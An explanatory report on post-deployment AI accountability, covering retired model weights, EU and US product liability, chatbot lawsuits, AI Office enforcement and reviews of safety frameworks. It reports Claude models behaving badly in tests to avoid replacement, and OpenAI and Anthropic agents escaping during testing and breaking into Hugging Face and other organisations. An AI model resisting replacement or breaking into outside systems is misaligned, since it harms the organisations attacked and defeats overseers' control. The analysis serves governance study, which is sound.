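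Neither the Code nor the state laws settle whether a developer should keep a retired model's weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. Its reasons included research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because in tests some Claude models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced.

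Keeping the weights also has a practical use in checking past evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall count a published evaluation as unverifiable if outsiders can no longer reach the version it describes. Retiring a closed model makes every test of it unverifiable by this standard, but a developer that has kept the weights can reopen access for an investigator. It should also archive the filters, system prompt and tool settings, because the weights alone won't reproduce what customers used.

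Deleting a retired model prevents later theft and saves the money and attention needed to guard an archived copy. But an encrypted copy kept offline is much easier to protect than a model in daily use, so the benefits of keeping one probably outweigh the risk for most retired models. Deletion makes more sense for a model that the developer withdrew because it was too dangerous to run. Even then, the developer should first test whether its other models share the fault, since it can't compare them with a deleted model.

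## Answering in court for harm after sale

A developer that reports an incident on time and corrects its model can still owe money to the people the model hurt. Regulators can fine a company or restrict its products, but injured people usually have to sue for compensation, and they have two main legal routes for doing so.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. The court therefore examines what the developer knew, when it knew it and what it did next.

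Under strict product liability, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful, as when a kettle's handle snaps and the water scalds someone. People harmed by a chatbot would not have to prove that the AI company was careless, but they may have to prove that a chatbot is a product. Lawyers often claim both strict liability and negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. Edelson's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI for a woman who feared that a former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence, combines negligence with strict liability for a defective design and a failure to warn.

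### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's 1985 product liability rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. If a company builds another developer's model into its own product, the model would probably count as a component, and its developer could be liable alongside that company.

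The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must turn it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Austria looks certain to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament. Directives don't normally create duties between private parties until a state adopts them, so injured Austrians would probably have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

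Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for damage to data, unless they used it for work at all. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. A customer whose AI agent makes a ruinous payment would therefore need another legal basis, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

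A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the maker still controls the product and the defect comes from:

- software, including an update
- a connected digital service that the product needs to work
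- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

A maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore remains responsible for new defects throughout the chatbot's life. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue security fixes, but a developer that fails to issue a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm. The developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal who exploited the flaw, but a court may reduce the compensation if the victim negligently ignored an available fix.

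The directive exempts open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A free model may still be covered, because a company can give something away as part of its business.

Victims normally have ten years from a product's release to sue, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years. If a developer releases a model in June 2027 and substantially modifies it in June 2030, it could face claims until June 2040, three years after the Code lets it discard the model's technical records.

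### Warning people after the sale in the United States

American product law varies by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary, holds sellers responsible for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. It sets four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
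2. It can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know of the risk.
3. It can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Many states, though not all, recognise some version of this duty. A chatbot's developer can meet the practical conditions more easily than a carmaker searching for the third owner of a used car, because the developer can show every user a message the next time they log in. A developer that provides a model through an API can reach its business customers but often not their users. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't identify everyone who has downloaded it.

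Warning users about a faulty product is different from warning strangers about a dangerous user. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn others about the shooter because it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The seven Tumbler Ridge suits that Edelson (2026) filed in April raise the same issue, but OpenAI's staff had already reviewed and banned the user in those cases.

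### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the Character.AI app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A missing age check could therefore support a product liability claim even if a character's opinions could not.

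The judge also kept Google in the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge found the allegations sufficient to support the claim that Google helped integrate its models into the app. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app. The ruling suggests that a model's developer can be liable as a component maker when another company sells the chatbot.

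Because this was an early ruling, the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, so no jury tested the allegations. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned at the time that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

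Two other orders in cases against OpenAI were procedural. National Law Review reports that a California court brought together 12 ChatGPT cases in February 2026. They include the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In April, a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself, because a parallel state case wouldn't resolve all the claims in the federal suit (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

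The stalking case came closest to a ruling on what a developer did after learning of a danger. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended the man's account on 8 April, the day the company says it first learned of the situation. The woman's lawyer says OpenAI had refused to act for months. The judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, but didn't decide whether OpenAI had delayed.

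| Case | Court and date | Outcome | Is the chatbot a product? | Did later conduct matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal court, Florida, 21 May 2025 | Nearly all claims continued; settlement agreed by January 2026 | Yes, for defects in design | The product ruling didn't depend on it |
| ChatGPT cases, including *Raine* | California Superior Court, 3 February 2026 | Cases brought together | Not decided | Not decided |
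| Murder-suicide case | Federal court, California, 13 April 2026 | Case continues | Not decided | Not decided |
| Stalking case | San Francisco court, April 2026 | Account stays blocked; logs disclosed | Not decided | Central to the dispute, but no finding of fault |

Later rulings are likely to address updates. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025, the family of a 23-year-old man alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). If a court accepts that the upgrade introduced the defect, ChatGPT's safety when OpenAI first released it will matter little.

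Plaintiffs may also win without a court deciding whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). When the harm comes from a false statement about someone, that person can sue for defamation. In July, Google failed to end such a suit over its AI's output (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

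### A known fault and a late fix

Suppose a software firm builds a medication assistant on a developer's model and launches it in the EU in January 2027. A clinic uses it to answer patients' questions. The firm's instructions require a nurse to check every dose, but the clinic has stopped these checks.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The developer updates the model, which now sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms |
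| 1 March | The developer's tests reveal the error in one in 2,000 answers about doses |
| 8 March | A filter that catches the error is ready, but the developer saves it for the next scheduled release and warns nobody |
| 10 April | A patient takes an overdose on the assistant's advice and needs hospital treatment |
| 1 May | The filter goes live |

In a negligence claim, the patient's lawyer would focus on the 33 days between 8 March and 10 April. American judges sometimes treat leaving out a precaution as negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of that harm (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. European courts weigh similar factors without a fixed formula.

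Suppose the model gives 200,000 answers a month about doses, of which 100 are wrong. If two of the wrong answers injure someone, at an average cost of €100,000, the expected harm is €200,000 a month, or about €360,000 over the 54 days the developer held the filter back. If releasing the filter early would have cost €50,000, the delay was unreasonable. Emailing customers would have cost almost nothing.

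The developer would blame the clinic for dropping the nurse's check. The patient could reply that busy clinics predictably skip checks, and a court might find both the developer and the clinic careless and divide the damages between them. The claim against the developer would be much weaker if the overdose had happened on 20 February. The developer didn't yet know about the error on that date, so the patient would have to prove that the developer should have tested the update better before release.

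Under the new directive, the patient could win in either case. The developer controlled the update that introduced the defect, so it couldn't argue that the model had been safe in January. It could escape liability for a February overdose by proving that no one could have found the fault, even with the most advanced knowledge available, but it found the fault in its own tests within two weeks.

The patient could claim the full amount from either the developer or the software firm, and whichever paid could then seek a share from the other. The clinic would count as the product's maker only if it put its own name on the assistant. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue it for negligence. Neither the clinic's failure to check doses nor a contract limiting the developer's liability would reduce what the developer owed the patient.

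The developer's best defence is that a wrong dose is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice about horseradish. The patient could answer that the fault lies in the software, which makes the same error in thousands of conversations. That argument is stronger when the software confuses units than when it gives bad advice about a marriage. The dispute resembles the one over design and expression in *Garcia*, and European courts haven't yet resolved it for chatbots.

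### Safety documents as evidence

Voluntary standards can influence these cases even though no regulator enforces them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts can use these standards to decide what reasonable care requires. It cites a 1932 case over cargo lost by tugboats that had no working radios. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

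A developer that follows the Code therefore has good evidence of care but no immunity, since a court may decide that the whole industry is careless. A developer that breaks its own safety framework is in a worse position. If the developer in the example had promised to fix dangerous faults within five days, the patient's lawyer could use that promise to show that it could have fixed the fault quickly. A company that had promised nothing would avoid this problem, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

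Under the EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, though the maker can rebut the presumption. Breaking the Code alone wouldn't trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary. No court has yet decided whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk count as safety rules of this kind.

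Candid documents can also help the people suing a developer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over its claims that its products were safe, and that their complaints cited the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Other developers may decide to publish less. A company's lawyers may tell engineers not to write down their doubts, or may run investigations themselves to keep the findings confidential.

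U.S. federal courts don't let a victim use a repair made after the injury as evidence of negligence or a defect. California has a similar rule for negligence but not for strict liability. These rules don't necessarily keep out the internal report that led to the repair.

Developers also take a legal risk if they avoid keeping records or refuse to disclose them. Under the EU directive, a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records could reduce a company's liability. That research didn't cover AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to the example. If the developer delayed its filter because early versions also blocked correct doses in emergencies,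 a memo from 8 March explaining this would be its best evidence.

### Lawsuits compared with regulation

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, so neither approach is enough alone.

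Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no rule mentions, such as the confused units in the example. That incentive shrinks when victims can't prove what caused their injuries. If a fault does €100 million of harm but only one victim in five can prove the cause, the developer pays about €20 million. A €30 million repair would then lose the company money even though it would save society far more. Causation is especially hard to prove when a user was already in distress.

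The EU directive eases this problem. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. The developer can still try to disprove either.

The directive leaves other gaps. Hugging Face couldn't use it against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company. A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

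A developer can also cause more damage than it can pay for. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Insurance can spread losses, and insurers can demand better safeguards before covering a company. But insurers have few past AI disasters to base prices on, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

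Since 1957 the United States has capped the nuclear power industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a similar cap to reward AI developers that adopt rigorous safety practices, though they acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the damage itself. A cap would also weaken developers' financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents, so it makes sense only if a regulator inspects the developers it protects.

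Some plaintiffs are asking courts to act before a disaster. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, citing incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders to change the companies' conduct. If the groups win, a judge will have to supervise technical safeguards, which a specialist regulator is better equipped to do.

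## Judging whether a developer has met its duties

Courts usually examine a developer's conduct only after someone has suffered harm. Before that, regulators, outside reviewers and the developer's staff can check its work, though each sees different evidence.

### Checks inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code sets out four roles for managing systemic risk. The table shows who would normally hold each role and what they should do if the monthly filter test from the earlier example fell from 95% to 80%.

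| Role | Usual holder | Response to the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Ask why the score fell and whether managers acted in time |
| Ownership | The heads of research and product | Restrict access and have the filter retrained |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Check the result, reassess the risk and go to the board if the owners do nothing |
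| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Confirm that staff ran the test as promised and reported the true score |

The executive who monitors risk must not also run research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. Otherwise, the head of product could decide that a failed test should not delay a launch. The Code treats this arrangement as sufficient but lets signatories adapt it to their own structure. In a small company, one board member can take the committee's place.

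A risk officer with a separate job title may still not be independent, because a chief executive who wants to launch may be able to dismiss the officer after a disagreement. A reviewer should find out who can remove the risk officer, and ask for the minutes of a meeting at which the officer delayed or changed a decision.

Few companies had described such roles in public by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having a senior risk officer was also 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. A company may have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention, but the AI Office can find out because signatories must tell it who holds each responsibility.

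Employees may know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. Signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the European Commission has opened its own confidential whistleblower tool.

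### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had four main powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes information requests, evaluations and corrective measures as an escalating sequence, backed by the power to impose fines:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documents, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance.
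2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents aren't enough, or its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

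The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but Article 101 as adopted in 2024 applies the 3% limit to those failures too.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for using these powers. Access can extend to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, and can include everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which the developer could otherwise use to study the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

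When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since frontier developers already hire many of the few organisations able to test their models.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to believe the provider broke the Act. Before fining a provider, it must send its findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuous violation that period starts when the violation ends.

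The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these talks aren't enough. If a provider offers during the talks to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

A private settlement can fix a fault faster than years of litigation, but customers and other developers may never learn what the fault was. A settlement also depends on the company being frank. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). At that time the Office couldn't compel them to do so.

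### The first requests and the staff to handle them

On 24 August, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

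Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays a Euractiv report that the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they have done about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question may be the most revealing, because a developer can give evaluators generous access and then ignore what they find.

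The Commission didn't send the safety questions to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no request may therefore have satisfied the Commission, or it may receive one later.

The Office has few people to read the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. McNeil reported that 38 more people would join to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff. In a study that Christoph cites, the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

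That number may be enough to handle paperwork. If ten providers each updated one Model Report every six months, the Office would receive 20 a year. Testing takes far more work. A full evaluation of one model can occupy specialists for weeks, and an investigation also needs lawyers.

The Office can draw on its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

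### Whether the Act covers models still under test

In the two cases furthest along, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations over the summer. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July. Both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened, so both cases depend heavily on the AI Act's exemption for testing before release.

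Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined that an agent would escape during a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent's escape means the company had put it into service. If he is right, Europe would need a new law to cover such escapes.

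An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't show that this law makes the developer responsible. The Act applies mainly when a developer places a model on the market, and a model that breaks into a company's servers hasn't been offered to anyone. Scannell's reading of the text is the better one for the research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

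The Commission has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the escape. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, was already on sale, so the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of testing it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

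Another difficulty is that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules. The duties had applied since 2025, but a company could object to a fine for conduct that predates this power. The Commission would avoid much of this problem if it could show that a weakness, such as poor monitoring of tests, continued past 2 August.

Neither company faces a formal case yet. Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing their replies to its requests for information and could open proceedings that month or in January. Opening proceedings wouldn't be a finding that either company had broken the law, and fines could take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases under its rules for large online platforms within months of those rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine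 in the first year.

### Enforcement in the United States

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty. The grounds include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a critical safety incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the publicity may matter more to it than the fine.

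New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's December 2025 announcement. Neither law gives officials the right to test a model, as the AI Office can, so they have to rely mainly on documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. If a framework promises that the company "may consider" pausing a launch when a model becomes dangerous, the company could launch the model without breaking that promise, as long as someone had thought about pausing.

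Federal regulators can act without an AI-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. A developer that told customers its models were under control while its records showed otherwise could face a deception case even if it had met every deadline in SB 53.

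### What outside reviewers have found

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tested a developer's safety argument in unusual depth. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this claim was correct.

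However, METR reached that conclusion mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk. A judgement based on limited capabilities can go out of date with the next model, so a reviewer shouldn't apply it to Anthropic's later releases.

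METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer may have good reason to withhold such examples, since they could show attackers what a monitor misses, but it can still let an independent reviewer see them and publish a conclusion.

Scorecards cover many more companies in less depth. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, judged the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

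A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another, so the newness of AI risk management can't fully explain the low scores. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

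The study scored companies' promises but didn't examine whether they kept them. It mostly checked whether a commitment was present, which involves some subjective judgement. One of its authors also led the work that supplied the benchmark, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Anthropic's results show why a reviewer needs both kinds of evidence. Its framework scored highest of the twelve in December 2025, but ten months later METR found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support one of its most important claims.

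Other outsiders have even less information, since none of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered a way to check which version of a model was answering. The Code addresses this by having evaluators test models directly, and the European Commission has called for experts to help it decide how independent and qualified those evaluators must be. Until it sets those requirements, a developer can describe almost any outside tester as independent.

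### Evidence from 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined whether there is visible evidence of monitoring and reporting when AI goes wrong. It covered 480 cases from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. The study compared each case with provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American standard. It used software to search the reports for words that suggested monitoring, disclosure, withdrawal and similar steps.

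In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, usually after outsiders exposed the harm. Only 24 incidents (5%) came to light through a company's own monitoring. The researchers classed 87.5% of those 24 as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

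The study labels the 77.1% "non-compliance", but Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027. No company could have broken them in any of these cases. A news story about a faulty hiring tool may also omit monitoring that the company carried out. The researchers acknowledge that their coding does not replace a legal assessment.

The comparison between internal and external detection is weaker still, because the researchers judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. A company that found a problem through its own monitoring therefore got credit for monitoring almost by definition. The number of compliant cases is also small. There were 21 among the 24 cases detected internally (87.5%) and about 24 among the 456 detected externally (5.3%), so slightly more of the compliant cases came from external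 detection.

The sample leaves out incidents that companies fixed quietly and deliberate misuse, which is one of the main dangers of frontier models. It can't show how well frontier developers meet their duties, but it shows that the public record usually contains too little evidence to tell. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion under the data-protection law in 92.2% of the 219 cases to which it applied.

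### How prepared 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed governments instead of companies. It rated 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, including institutions, technical evaluation and accountability, using public information up to 31 August. Its writers came from Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference itself.

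Most of the 24 countries had set up institutions to govern AI but were weaker at testing models, verifying what companies told them and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A developer in the other countries may have no official body to report to.

The assessment can show that a country has announced an office or a law, but public documents reveal little about whether either works. It would give a low score to an effective arrangement that is kept secret, and could give a high score to a well-publicised office with no staff. The World Internet Conference warns against using the results to rank countries. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies that governments would have to supervise.

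Several of these projects share reviewers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the conference's study and chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, and two of the scorecard's authors contributed to the conference's study. Agreement among these projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among reviewers who had worked separately, though the overlap is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't make the findings wrong.

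### A checklist for reviewers

Most of the evidence in the table is in company files that only the developer, a regulator or an auditor can open. Customers and journalists can ask for it, and can check published frameworks, model reports and incident dates without permission. If a document is missing, the developer may have done the work but can't show that it did. Some rows cover legal duties or commitments under the Code, and others cover the good practice described in earlier sections.

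| Duty | Evidence that the developer met it | Sign that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which rules apply | A dated compute estimate from before the main training run, and notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold | The first estimate dates from after release |
| Assign responsibility | Named people in all four roles, and minutes of a decision that the risk officer changed | The head of product also approves the risk assessment |
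| Justify the release | A Model Report with measurable limits and conditions that would overturn the decision | The company will act only if it "believes" the risk has become unacceptable |
| Reassess after changes | A log that links every snapshot, filter and tool to its latest tests | A new tool went live before its evaluation ended |
| Monitor misuse | Totals for accounts reviewed, suspended and restored on appeal, with detection times | The company can produce only a few chosen success stories |
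| Admit outside evaluators | Published selection criteria and a written answer to each recommendation | An evaluator lost access after reporting a flaw |
| Track changes in use | The forecast from the Model Report beside actual monthly figures | A sensitive use doubled and nobody reviewed it |
| Secure the weights | A register of every copy, access reviews at least every six months, and outside test reports | Staff find a copy that isn't in the register |
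| Report serious incidents | Times for the first signal, the first reasonable suspicion and the report | The company counts its deadline from the end of its own investigation |
| Restrict or withdraw a dangerous model | Written authority for staff on duty to stop the model, and a timed drill | The model failed a release condition but stayed on sale on the same terms |
| Warn customers | Dated notices sent soon after the company confirmed a fault | A finished fix waited for the next scheduled update and nobody warned customers |
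| Keep records | Staff can retrieve the evaluations, filters and settings for a retired model | The incident file survives but the evaluations that would explain it are gone |
| Follow the safety framework | A list of failures, with reasons and repairs | The list is empty after several years, or the company loosened a rule just before a launch that would have broken it |
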